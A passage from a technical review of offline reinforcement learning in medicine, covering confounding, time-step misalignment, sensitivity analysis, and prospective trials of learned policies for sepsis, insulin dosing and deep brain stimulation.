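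Decisions to stop life-prolonging treatment cause a similar problem. Doctors may withdraw vasopressors from a dying patient to focus on comfort. If the record omits this decision, it shows only that they reduced the drugs as the patient got worse. A paper in AMIA's *Code Red on the Range* (2026), a medical informatics conference session on sepsis, calls the result "toxic mimicry". One model it describes lowered vasopressors as lactate rose, although rising lactate usually means the circulation is failing.

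Insulin dosing is less prone to confounding because the record includes the main reason for a dose, the glucose reading. Confounding can still occur, as in the earlier example of the unlogged snack.

### Why pessimism does not help

Pessimistic methods such as conservative Q-learning (CQL) avoid treatments that have too little data. In the sepsis example, 6,000 patients received each dose, so such a method would not avoid either dose for lack of data. The standard error of the five-point difference is 0.8 points. With a hundred times as many patients, it would shrink to 0.08, but the estimated difference would still have the wrong sign.

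Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, explain the difficulty in terms of possible worlds. The bottom row of the first table could come from a world in which doctors chose doses at random and the high dose kills people, or from one in which the high dose saves lives and doctors gave it to the sickest patients. Both worlds produce identical records when severity is missing, so no algorithm can distinguish them using the records alone.

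Pace and colleagues measure this ambiguity by training several models, each with its own invented hidden factor. Every model has to reproduce the recorded treatments and outcomes. The models then estimate the value of each treatment, and the variance of their estimates, *u*, measures how much that value depends on the hidden factor. The method subtracts a multiple of it from the usual Bellman target:

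new target = Bellman target − λ · u(s, a)

They added this penalty to CQL and tested it on fluid and vasopressor treatment, using records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays. They hid some variables from the learner but used them when estimating the value of the learned policy. Higher scores are better:

| Hidden from the learner | Behavioural cloning | CQL | CQL with the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
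| Nothing | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Age | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 chosen variables | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

CQL's lead over cloning disappeared when only age was hidden, and the new penalty recovered part of the loss. Cloning doesn't use outcomes, so a false link between treatment and outcome cannot mislead it, but it still loses information about whom to treat.

These scores are off-policy estimates, and the records surely lack factors beyond the 14 that Pace and colleagues removed. The method also considers only a few possible hidden factors, so agreement between its models doesn't rule out confounding. In the sepsis example, the penalty could weaken the learner's preference for the low dose, but it could not show that the high dose is better.

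### What sensitivity analysis can establish

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how strong hidden confounding would have to be to overturn a result. Namkoong and colleagues describe its strength by a number Γ, the most that a hidden factor can multiply the odds of receiving one treatment instead of another. In the sepsis example, the odds of the high dose are 2 to 1 for severely ill patients and 1 to 2 for the others, so Γ is 4. Researchers without data on severity would not know this, but they could calculate the possible death rates for several values:

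| Assumed Γ | Always low dose | Always high dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 23.3% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 21.2–25.8% | 25.8–31.1% |
| 4 | 15.2–39.1% | 18.7–44.8% |

The ranges meet at a Γ of about 1.3, so even mild confounding could cancel the apparent advantage of the low dose. Any intensive-care doctor would expect severity to change the odds by more than that, so the researchers should drop their conclusion. But they cannot use this analysis to find the right one, because the ranges at Γ = 4 overlap almost completely. They also cannot determine the true value of Γ from the records, so someone has to judge it, preferably with help from the clinicians who made the decisions.

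Hidden causes are much harder to handle in a series of decisions than in a single one. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which treatment has no effect and a hidden factor determines the outcome. Suppose half of patients have a factor that guarantees survival and the rest die. At each of ten decisions, doctors treat 59% of those who will survive and 41% of those who won't, which corresponds to a Γ of 2. Among patients treated all ten times, survivors then outnumber deaths by 32 to 1. Off-policy evaluation would estimate 97% survival for always treating and 3% for never treating, although true survival is 50% for both.

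Namkoong and colleagues therefore developed a method for cases where hidden factors affect only one known decision, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival. In a sepsis simulation with a true Γ of 5, the method could confirm for any Γ up to 5.6 that giving antibiotics was better than withholding them, while a cruder method could do so only up to 1.75. The method is useful when later care follows a protocol based on recorded measurements. It fits vasopressors poorly, because clinicians may adjust the dose for days according to what they see at the bedside.

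### Severity inside the reward

Severity can distort a result even when the records include it. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, gave its learner 421 features of each patient, including stroke severity on admission. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, which the original stroke affects much more than the choice of drug does.

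With this reward, fitted Q-evaluation gave the CQL policy an advantage of 0.0069 over the doctors. Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the advantage to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. The study then trained a separate model to predict each patient's outcome from information available before treatment, and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The advantage fell to 0.0025, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the outcome was disability after one year, the advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

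In theory this adjustment should not change the gap between the two policies, because it subtracts the same pre-treatment prediction from the value of each. The drop in the advantage suggests that the original Q-functions had not fully separated the effect of severity from that of treatment. The adjustment may also remove some real benefit, but the study estimates this loss at no more than about 27%, too little to explain the drop. Even the original advantage was only about 0.06 points on a disability scale from 0 to 6.

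The advantage of 0.0101 had nevertheless passed a common sensitivity check, with an *E-value* of 18.37. The E-value is how strongly a hidden factor would need to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain the result away, and few plausible factors have associations that strong. The study argues that E-values apply to unmeasured factors, whereas here the problem came through the reward. Another, simpler reason to distrust the figure is that the study derives it from the advantage divided by its standard error, so a trivial gain can have a large E-value if the estimate is precise.

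### Seeing the result before the decision

Standard reinforcement learning assumes decisions at equal intervals, but hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times. Researchers usually deal with this by dividing each record into blocks and averaging what happened in each one. Most sepsis studies, including the one behind the AI Clinician, use four-hour blocks. Suppose one patient's record contains these events, with blood pressure in mmHg and a usual target of at least 65:

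| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:00–8:00 | Pressure averages 72 |
| 9:00 | Pressure is 55 |
| 9:15 | Doctor starts a vasopressor |
| 10:00 | Pressure is 70 |
| 11:00 | Pressure is 76 |
| 12:00–16:00 | Pressure averages 75 |

The average blood pressure for the block from 8:00 to 12:00 is 67. If researchers pair it with the treatment given in the same block, the doctor seems to have started a vasopressor at a pressure of 67, when the pressure was 55. Two of the three readings in that average came after the drug, so the learner has information about the drug's effect before choosing whether to give it.

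Averaging blood pressure over a period that includes the treatment can make a good drug look useless. If a patient's pressure is 55 when a vasopressor is started, the recorded average will be fairly normal if the drug works, but will stay at 55 if it fails. When a new patient later arrives with a pressure of 55, the most similar treated patients in the policy's training records are therefore those for whom the drug failed.

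Shengpu Tang, Jiayu Yao, Jenna Wiens and Sonali Parbhoo examined this error in *Off by a beat* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026). According to Emory University, where Tang works, they found it in 80% of the papers on reinforcement learning for sepsis that they checked, including their own earlier work. Policies trained with the error recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states.

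In their simulations, a policy trained with the error left mortality unchanged, while correcting the error reduced mortality by 8 to 10%. These results come from simulations based on clinical data, so the benefit for real patients could be quite different, but they suggest that the error can remove all of a policy's benefit. Testing on records with the same misalignment does not reveal the error, because the policy also receives information from the future during the test.

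### Reversing cause and effect

The correction is simple. Researchers pair each treatment with the patient's state in the preceding block, which contains nothing that happened after the treatment. But this causes a different problem in the example:

| Version of events | Pressure before | Action | Pressure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 55 | Start vasopressor | 70 |
| State from the same block | 67 | Start vasopressor | 75 |
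| State from the preceding block | 72 | Start vasopressor | 67 |

In the last row, the low reading that prompted the vasopressor is counted as part of its result, so the drug seems to have lowered the patient's blood pressure from 72 to 67.

Frost and colleagues measured how often this reversal occurs in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They found 39,342 pairs in which a high glucose reading was followed by an increase in insulin, and 2,049 in which a low reading was followed by a decrease or a stop. When both events in a pair fall into the same block, the preceding-block method puts the reading after the dose change it triggered. This happened to more than 70% of pairs with one-hour blocks, and to a larger share with longer blocks.

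The share is so high because clinicians act quickly. Nurses typically raised the insulin 14 minutes after a high reading. If readings come at random times, two events 14 minutes apart fall into the same one-hour block 77% of the time and the same four-hour block 94% of the time. Blocks would have to be shorter than 28 minutes to keep most such pairs in the right order.

Some reversals do not mislead the learner. If glucose has been high for hours, for example, the preceding block also shows high glucose, so the insulin increase still makes sense. Reversals mislead the learner most when the change is sudden, and sudden changes are often the most dangerous for the patient.

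Averaging also hides extremes. Readings of 50 and 150 mg/dL in one block average 100, which looks like perfect control. Averaged doses can also describe a treatment that nobody gave. Two hours at four units an hour followed by two hours at zero becomes four hours at two units an hour.

Shorter time steps reduce these problems but do not remove them. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours. The one- and two-hour steps performed best overall, at least with a static behaviour policy.

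### A simulated trial with irregular decisions

Frost and colleagues then tested how much the blocks harm a learned policy. They changed the simglucose simulator so that each basal insulin rate stayed in place for a random time between 10 minutes and two hours. A moderately good policy, trained online on 18 of the 30 virtual patients, stood in for the clinician and produced 10 million records. Frost and colleagues prepared these records in four ways:

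- with the original decision times
- with each decision split into separate ten-minute decisions
- in two-hour blocks
- in four-hour blocks

The blocks used the preceding-block method, which stops the learner from looking ahead, so the experiment measured the damage that remains. Frost and colleagues trained behavioural cloning, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and CQL 50 times on each version, then tested the policies on six new virtual patients for up to 48 hours at a time.

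With the original times, IQL and CQL clearly outperformed the policy that had produced the records. Results were worse with ten-minute decisions, worse again with two-hour blocks, and worst with four-hour blocks. Every method trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the policy it had learned from, and normalized reward was up to 60% lower than with training on the original times. Cloned policies trained on blocks ended almost every run early, with glucose below 10 or above 600 mg/dL.

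Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect the problem. For policies trained on two- or four-hour blocks, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times higher than they achieved, although these policies at best matched the one that had produced the records. It had been trained on the same rearranged events, so a dose that looked good in training also looked good in evaluation. With the original times or ten-minute decisions, its predictions for IQL and CQL were fairly accurate.

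The ten-minute version kept events in the right order, so its weaker results need another explanation. A policy trained on it chooses doses as if it could change them every ten minutes, but in the irregular simulator a dose could stay in place for two hours. Yet the results were also disappointing when these policies could change the dose every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that splitting a two-hour infusion into twelve decisions gives small errors more chances to build up and move the patient into unfamiliar states.

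The experiment probably exaggerates the harm from blocks in some respects. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their decision times were random, whereas clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates, and that the simulator has fewer measurements than a hospital record. They also never tested a policy trained on four-hour blocks by having it decide once every four hours, so some of its poor performance may come from acting at an unfamiliar pace, not from the reversed events. The distinction may not matter much for a hospital, because its staff would not follow a four-hour schedule either.

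### Learning with the original times

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping each decision at its recorded time and telling the learner how long it lasted. A *semi-Markov decision process* is a version of the usual framework that allows for such varying gaps. If a decision lasts Δ time steps, with rewards p₁ to p_Δ along the way, the target for its value becomes:

p₁ + γ·p₂ + … + γ^(Δ−1)·p_Δ + γ^Δ · V(s′)

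If γ is 0.99 per ten-minute step, the value of the next state is weighted at 98% when that state comes 20 minutes later and at 89% when it comes two hours later. An ordinary update would weight it at 99% in both cases.

The larger benefit of a semi-Markov learner is that it accounts for doses that stay in place for an unpredictable time. Suppose a policy raises the insulin rate by two units an hour for someone with a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit. Over ten minutes this adds a third of a unit, which eventually lowers glucose by about 17 mg/dL. Over two hours it adds four units, which eventually lowers glucose by 200 mg/dL. A learner trained on ten-minute decisions evaluates the increase as if it could always be reversed at the next reading. A semi-Markov learner includes the two-hour cases in its estimate, which favors more cautious dosing.

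Of 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 regrouped their data into equal intervals, and only one explicitly modeled irregular decision times. Modeling irregular times depends on accurate timestamps, but hospital staff do not always enter data as events happen. If a nurse records a dose change 20 minutes late, cause and effect can still appear in the wrong order.

### Insulin4RL

Frost and Harris built *Insulin4RL*, a set of insulin decisions from intensive care, to preserve the original timing. It places a decision at every glucose reading, since that is when a clinician would most likely ask a program for advice. The state is a list of up to 400 events from the past week, each with its value and how many minutes ago it occurred, so the values don't need to be averaged.

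Frost and Harris identify the clinician's response by looking for a change in the insulin rate from 5 minutes before the reading to 30 minutes after it. The window ends earlier if another reading is about to follow. If the rate stays the same, they record a decision to leave it alone. A learner needs examples of such decisions, which hospital records rarely mark.

Because the window starts before the reading, the state can include a glucose value measured up to five minutes after the dose change. This technically looks ahead, but it should do almost no harm because insulin has little effect on glucose in that time. The end of the window is more of a concern. If a nurse raises the insulin 40 minutes after a high reading and the next reading is an hour later, the dataset records a decision to do nothing. Any fall in glucose from the extra insulin then makes inaction look better than it was.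 Most responses probably do fall inside the window, since the typical delay is 14 minutes.

Frost and Harris trained IQL and CQL with both ways of treating time. The ordinary version discounted the future by 5% per decision, and the semi-Markov version by 0.1% per minute. The two agree when decisions are about 51 minutes apart, but over a four-hour gap the ordinary version discounts by 5% and the semi-Markov version by 21%. With the same networks and patient data, the learned policies had different estimated returns, and semi-Markov IQL had the highest. Because these estimates come from fitted Q-evaluation, they show that the treatment of time affects the learned policy, but not which policy would be better for patients.

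Confounding remains even when the timing is accurate. Frost and Harris acknowledge that clinicians may respond to bedside visual cues that aren't in the database. For example, a nurse who sees that a patient has stopped eating may cut the insulin before glucose falls. If the patient's glucose then stays level, the learner may conclude that the original dose was too high and recommend the same cut for a patient who is still eating.

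## Tests of learned policies in people

Few policies learned from medical records have guided a patient's treatment. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026. Three tested a policy in a prospective human trial, which follows patients as they receive treatment. Two used a simulator, and the other 45 used only past records.

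Of the 50 studies, 36 used a version of MIMIC, a database of a Boston hospital's intensive-care records that outside researchers can obtain. A team can train and publish a policy from MIMIC without knowing any clinician who could try it, which may be one reason so few policies have been tested in patients. The three teams that did test theirs in patients had all trained on data from their own clinics.

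At least 14 of the 50 studies, including the AI Clinician, are about sepsis, and all of them used only past records. A sepsis trial has to be large because its main outcome is death. Investigators would need about 4,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 22.5% to 20%. A trial that measures time in range needs far fewer patients because each one contributes a detailed measurement. One randomized insulin trial in Shanghai planned to enroll 142 people in total.

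### Insulin doses for hospital patients

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a system that recommends insulin injections for hospital patients. They developed it from the records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes. One neural network, the patient model, learned to predict how glucose responds to treatment. A second network, the policy, learned by trial and error on this model, so nobody received an experimental dose during training. Training also penalized doses that differed from those clinicians had given.

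The patient model was rough, with an average error of about 38 mg/dL in its glucose predictions. The reward peaked at about 112 mg/dL and was lowest for any reading under 70 or above about 219, so a reading of 40 scored the same as one of 69. Only the policy's training to imitate clinicians could teach it to avoid severe lows more than mild ones.

Wang and colleagues tested their system on past patients' cases before using it with current patients. They had the system and 15 doctors choose doses for 40 past patients, and compared the choices with those of three specialists. The system's doses differed from the specialists' by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. For past patients at another hospital, specialists who did not know the source of each plan preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's in about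 65% of comparisons. Endocrinologists then reviewed the system's recommendations at the bedside for 20 current patients and used the ones they approved.

The trial included 16 inpatients, each for up to five days. A doctor confirmed the insulin regimen twice a day and could reject any recommendation. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
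| Average finger-prick glucose | 200 mg/dL | 155 mg/dL |
| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below range | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Average glucose fell considerably, while time below range hardly changed and no one had severe hypoglycemia. But the trial had no control group, and people who enter hospital with poorly controlled diabetes usually improve once staff adjust their insulin and serve regular meals. In calculating their sample size, Wang and colleagues had assumed that clinicians' own adjustments would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L (45 mg/dL), which is exactly how much it fell with the system. The trial is therefore good evidence that doctors can use the system safely for a few days under supervision, but it gives no reason to think the system doses better than they do.

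### A randomized trial with an uncertain method

In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals to one of two groups for five days. In the first group, doctors reviewed and confirmed daily recommendations from an AI system. In the control group, senior endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience chose the insulin doses.

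| Measure | AI system | Senior doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time between 54 and 70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Patients with glucose under 40 mg/dL | 0 | 0 |

Ying and colleagues aimed to show that the system was no more than 6 percentage points worse on time in range. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, which met that goal but did not show that the system was better. A system that matches senior specialists would still be useful in a hospital that has none.

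It is unclear whether this counts as a test of reinforcement learning. Ying and colleagues describe the system as using AI and machine learning, but do not mention reinforcement learning. They cite a 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues for the method, not the work of Wang and colleagues. The two projects share a hospital and several authors, but that is not enough to conclude that they used the same algorithm.

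### Random stimulation of the brain

The trial that came closest to free exploration involved patients with Parkinson's disease. Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain to reduce tremor and slowness of movement. Standard devices stimulate at a fixed strength that a clinician chooses, which drains the battery and can cause side effects such as impaired speech. Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to adjust the strength every two seconds in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*.

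The policy's input was 20 seconds of beta activity, a brain rhythm that tends to be stronger when symptoms are worse. At each step, the policy lost one point if beta activity was above a threshold. It also lost up to 0.3 points for stimulation, with a larger penalty for stronger stimulation. Leaving aside later effects, full stimulation was therefore worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of high beta activity by more than 30 percentage points.

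To collect the first training data, Gao and colleagues had a controller choose the stimulation strength at random, between a lower limit that kept patients from getting too little stimulation and an upper limit set at the patient's usual strength. Once the learned policies clearly outperformed the random controller, Gao and colleagues added sessions run by those policies to the training data. They retrained the policies between monthly visits and tested two to four of them on each trial day.

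The researchers call this offline learning, and each policy did learn from a fixed set of records. But over several months the process was also a slow form of online learning, because earlier policies produced data for later ones. The FDA had granted an exemption for research on the device, an ethics board had approved the protocol, and all four participants gave written consent.

The treatment also made exploration much safer than it would be with insulin. Sessions lasted 5 to 20 minutes under close clinical supervision, and staff could return to the usual setting at any time. A ten-minute session includes 300 decisions, while a pump that sets the insulin dose every five minutes would take more than a day to make that many, with dozens of earlier doses still acting at each one.

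The learned policies used 20 to 55% less stimulation energy than the fixed setting. Gao and colleagues also measured how fast participants could open and close a hand, recorded tremor with a watch, and asked participants to rate each session. None of these measures was part of the training reward, so they could show whether a policy reduced beta activity without helping the patient. In most comparisons, these measures did not differ significantly from those under standard stimulation.

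With only four participants, this result does not show that the treatments work equally well. Unlike Ying and colleagues, Gao and colleagues did not test whether any loss of benefit was smaller than a stated margin. Learned policies controlled the stimulation for about 15 hours in total, which is too short to show how patients would do at home.

The study also checked off-policy evaluation against results in people, which is not possible with hospital records. For each participant, Gao and colleagues trained a model of how brain activity and symptoms respond to stimulation, used it to estimate the returns of six policies, and compared the estimates with the returns in the clinic. The model generally ranked the policies better than importance sampling did. Six policies per person is a limited test, but the same kind of check is possible for any treatment that allows many brief sessions.

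### Prompts that people can ignore

The third trial in Frost and colleagues' list dealt with rehabilitation after prostate surgery. In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a system that personalizes behavioral support, such as pelvic floor exercises, and tested it in a pilot study.

Phone prompts have suited learning on people because a badly timed prompt does little harm. Zhao credits HeartSteps, a series of studies on encouraging physical activity, with helping to establish the *micro-randomized trial*. This design randomizes each person repeatedly, for example each time the phone could suggest a walk, instead of once as in an ordinary trial. A learning algorithm can then adjust the randomization probabilities to favor the prompts that seem to work. HeartSteps also helped establish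 the use of *contextual bandits*, algorithms that take the current situation into account but focus on immediate results.

Such a trial avoids two problems with medical records. Researchers know the exact probability of every choice the program made, so they don't have to estimate it before using importance sampling. And because the program assigns prompts at random, hidden causes cannot systematically favor one option.

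The reward is usually short-term, such as the number of steps someone takes soon after the prompt. Zhao notes that increasing this reward may not improve lasting health, and that people may get used to repeated messages or find them a burden. A missing response may mean that the person has given up on the app, so a learner that discards missing responses will overrate prompts that drive people away.

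### Automation without random doses

Other systems adapt to patients or automate their treatment without trying random actions. Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses*, tested an app for people with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin several times a day. Once a week, its algorithm updates the person's settings for background and mealtime insulin:

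1. It fits a model of the person's glucose to the past week's readings, meals and doses, using earlier weeks as a starting point.
2. It calculates which settings would have given the best control in that week.
3. It moves the current settings towards these values, and moves them further when the model fits the data well and the estimate is more certain.
4. It makes the change less aggressive if glucose was trending low after meals.

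Suppose someone takes 20 units of background insulin a day, and the model estimates that 26 would have been best. If the algorithm gives the old and new values equal weight, it recommends 23. Each patient's policy changes during treatment, but every change follows the model's best estimate. The drawback is that the algorithm never deliberately tests an alternative, so it depends on the model being right about doses the person has not taken.

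Kobayati and colleagues randomly assigned 84 adults to this app or to a version without the weekly updates. After 12 weeks, average A1C had fallen from 8.6% in both groups to 8.1% with the updates and 8.5% without them. The adjusted difference was 0.40 points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75). Neither group had any severe hypoglycemia. The group with updates reported more adverse events (22 against 4), but 12 of the 22 were respiratory infections, and the investigators judged none of the group's three serious events to be related to the study.

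The sensor data, however, showed no significant difference between the groups in time in range or time below range. Kobayati and colleagues attribute this partly to an early sensor model and to the variability of treatment with injections. The control group's settings changed very little, so the trial compared weekly adjustment with almost none. A nurse who reviewed the readings every week might have done just as well. Three earlier randomized trials of similar advice systems had found no improvement in glucose control.

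The algorithm seemed to personalize treatment. By the last week it had raised both kinds of insulin for 12 people, lowered both for 11, and raised one and lowered the other for the remaining 19. A rule that changed everyone's dose in the same direction would have been wrong for many of them.

Some participants experimented with the app themselves. One told interviewers that when their glucose was low, they entered 15 and then 20 grams of carbohydrate to find out how much they could eat before the app recommended insulin. This was harmless, but it shows that a program's inputs can change once people learn how it responds.

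Neural networks have also controlled insulin pumps in trials, but with little freedom to learn a new policy. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a pilot crossover trial that compared a neural-network controller with model predictive control (MPC). Time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.5% with MPC, and time below range was almost identical. The network needed only a sixth of the computation.

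*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomized trials, describes a similar design called AIDANET. Six adults used it at home for a week, before or after a week with their usual commercial system. Its network takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version. In 99% of cases, its small automatic doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units, which would change glucose by at most 1.6 mg/dL in someone with a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit. If every difference went in the same direction for an hour, the effects could add up to 19 mg/dL.

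Researchers can check a network like this against the original controller before any patient uses it, because a correct dose is known for every input. They cannot check a policy meant to outperform its source this way, because they have no equivalent set of correct doses.

The neural network in *robust artificial pancreas*, a system from Oregon, has a narrower task. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) trained it to detect unannounced meals and estimate their size for dosing. In a randomized crossover trial, it detected 83.3% of meals, after 25.9 minutes on average. About one detection in six was false, and insulin given for a meal that nobody ate can cause low blood sugar. Even a network that never explores can therefore create a new danger, but researchers can measure its error rate on recorded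 meals beforehand.

### From silent running to automatic control

Zhao arranges the evidence for a learned policy as a ladder with six rungs. Each rung depends on the ones below it and doesn't replace them:

| Rung | Question |
|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the states, actions and reward represent the real clinical decision? |
| Identification | Can the records support a fair comparison between treatments? |
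| Estimation | Does the policy appear to improve outcomes, and how uncertain is this? |
| Stress testing | Does the result hold for subgroups and under plausible changes? |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help when people use it in practice? |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? |

None of the 45 retrospective studies goes beyond the fourth rung. Zhao regards good retrospective results as an early stage of research and objects only when researchers describe a high estimated return as a clinical improvement.

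Prospective testing can start without any risk from the policy's doses. In *silent running*, the program receives live data and records its recommendations, but clinicians do not see them. This can reveal faults that do not appear in a cleaned-up research database, such as a laboratory result that arrives an hour after the recommendation was due. It also exposes a policy that learned to rely on information from the future, because live data contains none.

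Silent testing cannot show what the recommended doses would have done. Suppose a patient has a glucose of 220 mg/dL, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 50 mg/dL. The silent program recommends four units, the doctor gives two, and glucose falls to 120. The record shows a disagreement and a good result, but not that four units would have lowered glucose to 20 mg/dL. Researchers can ask specialists to judge the disagreements, or use off-policy evaluation, with its usual weaknesses.

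When the program gives advice, patients begin to receive some of the doses it recommends. Researchers can then see whether the advice improves outcomes, whether staff understand it, and how much time it takes. Wang and colleagues and Ying and colleagues stopped at this stage. Automatic control removes the person who approves each dose, so researchers can observe the full effect of the policy's own decisions only at that stage. Gao and colleagues reached automatic control for short sessions, within limits that clinicians had set.

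None of these stages can rule out rare harm without enough patients and time. If no event occurs during T years of treatment, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/T per year, using the usual 95% limit. None of the three insulin advice trials saw a case of severe hypoglycemia, but they support very different conclusions:

| Trial | People using the system | Total treatment time | Highest rate of severe lows still plausible |
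|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | up to 80 days | 14 per person per year |
| Ying and colleagues | 75 | up to 375 days | 3 per person per year |
| Kobayati and colleagues | 42 | about 9.7 years | 1 per person every 3 years |

In Fox and colleagues' simulations, a learner failed catastrophically once in every 12 years of treatment. To rule out a rate that high in people, a trial would need about 36 patient-years without such a failure, for example 36 people treated for a year each. This is feasible in an insulin pump trial, but a five-day hospital study would provide far less.

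### When clinicians override the advice

If clinicians can reject a recommendation, a trial tests the combination of program and clinician, which Zhao calls a joint human–AI policy. The probability that a patient receives a particular dose becomes:

P(dose) = P(program recommends it) · P(clinician accepts it) + P(clinician rejects the advice) · P(clinician chooses it instead)

Suppose two units of insulin is the correct dose, and a faulty program recommends two units in 90% of cases and four in the other 10%. Clinicians accept the two-unit recommendations and change the four-unit ones to two, so every patient receives the correct dose. Investigators report 90% adoption and no hypoglycemia. Without clinicians to correct it, the program would give a potentially fatal dose in 10% of cases.

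Doctors in Wang and colleagues' trial rejected 9.8% of recommendations, but the adoption rate does not distinguish minor differences of opinion from serious mistakes. In Ying and colleagues' trial, doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations, so patients received nearly what the program advised. The eight rejections still matter if the program is to work alone. If all eight rejected doses were dangerous, there would be about one dangerous dose for every nine patients over five days.

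High adoption can also mean that people have stopped checking. Zhao warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. In Kobayati and colleagues' trial, the clinical team had to approve any change of more than 30% from a person's starting or last approved settings. The team reviewed 50 such changes and approved all of them without modification. The algorithm may have been right each time, or the review may have been a formality. Participants disagreed more often, overriding 41 of the 504 weekly recommendations.

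The joint policy can change even when the program doesn't. In Wang and colleagues' bedside study, endocrinologists reviewed recommendations again after at least two weeks of working with the system and adopted 77.5% of them, considerably more than the first time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust. A short trial with cautious new users may therefore be a poor guide to what happens a year later, when staff are used to the system and check it less.

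Overrides can also bias the analysis if researchers leave out the days when doctors rejected the advice. Suppose doctors follow the advice on 90 patient-days, and 5% of those days include a low. They reject it on another 10 days, when patients are unstable, and 30% of those days include a low. Counting only the days when doctors followed the advice gives a rate of 5%, but the rate for the whole group is 7.5%. Ying and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing everyone in the group they were assigned to. That comparison measures the effect of offering the advice, which is what a hospital needs to know before adopting it. To find out how the program would perform alone, researchers also need the rejected doses, the reasons for rejecting them, and what patients received instead.

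This information is essential for an insulin pump because a doctor who can check two recommendations a day cannot check the 288 that a pump makes. A trial in which doctors approve the doses cannot show that a pump would be safe without that approval, so the pump's own limits and shields have to catch the mistakes that doctors caught in the trial.

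## Updating a policy after it reaches patients

A trial tests a policy on particular patients over a particular period. Afterwards the patients and their care keep changing, so a policy that stays the same can slowly become unsafe. Updating it brings back the risk of learning on patients, because the program can learn only a limited amount from the doses it already gives and may need to try others.

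### How a fixed policy becomes outdated

Patients gain or lose weight, grow up, or start other drugs. Hospitals buy new sensors and revise their treatment guidelines. Zhao notes that users may also learn to anticipate the system.

The policy also changes the situations it has to handle. If the previous controller usually kept glucose near 180 mg/dL and the new policy keeps it near 120, the new policy works mostly in a range where the old records are sparse and hypoglycemia is closer. Zhao therefore treats a policy's distance from past practice as a sign of how much of the policy remains untested.

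Suppose a person with type 1 diabetes needs 36 units of insulin a day when the policy is trained. The 1,800 rule gives a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit. Over the next year the person loses weight, becomes more sensitive to insulin and needs only 27 units a day, so the factor rises to about 67. The policy's inputs cover glucose, insulin and carbohydrate over the past four hours, but not weight or sensitivity. At 300 mg/dL, with a target of 120, the policy still gives (300 − 120) / 50 = 3.6 units, which now lowers glucose by 240 mg/dL instead of 180, to 60 mg/dL.

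The error grows with the dose, so it is easy to miss at small doses. At 200 mg/dL the policy gives 1.6 units and glucose falls to 93, which looks like good control. Stopping basal insulin once glucose is falling would offset part of the excess from a larger dose, but only after a delay.

Zhao recommends monitoring doses, outcomes and overrides after launch, and responding to a serious change with a review, a new prospective test or a return to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version fixes a bad update, but it would not help here because the earlier versions also learned from data collected before the person lost weight.

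### Retraining on the policy's own records

The most cautious way to update is to retrain the policy from time to time on the records it has produced, without adding experimental doses. The first difficulty is deciding how much old data to keep. If the person's sensitivity changed suddenly, and the records cover 200 days before the change and 50 days after, the average correction factor is about 53. A policy based on that average gives 3.4 units at 300 mg/dL, which lowers glucose to about 75, still well below the target.

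Using only the 50 recent days would remove the outdated records but might leave too little data. Emerson and colleagues' offline learner did poorly with three weeks of data and well with about 100 days. By the time 100 days of data were collected, a person who is still losing weight would have changed again.

The other difficulty is that the policy's records lack variety. A policy that always gives 3.6 units at 300 mg/dL produces records of only that dose. Retraining on them can show that the dose now causes lows, but not how well 2.7 units would work, and a pessimistic learner will tend to stay with the only dose in its data. A physiological model can estimate the effect of untried doses. If each unit is assumed to lower glucose by the same amount, a fall of 240 mg/dL after 3.6 units is enough to estimate the new factor. Kobayati and colleagues' weekly updates relied on a model in this way.

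### Starting from other patients

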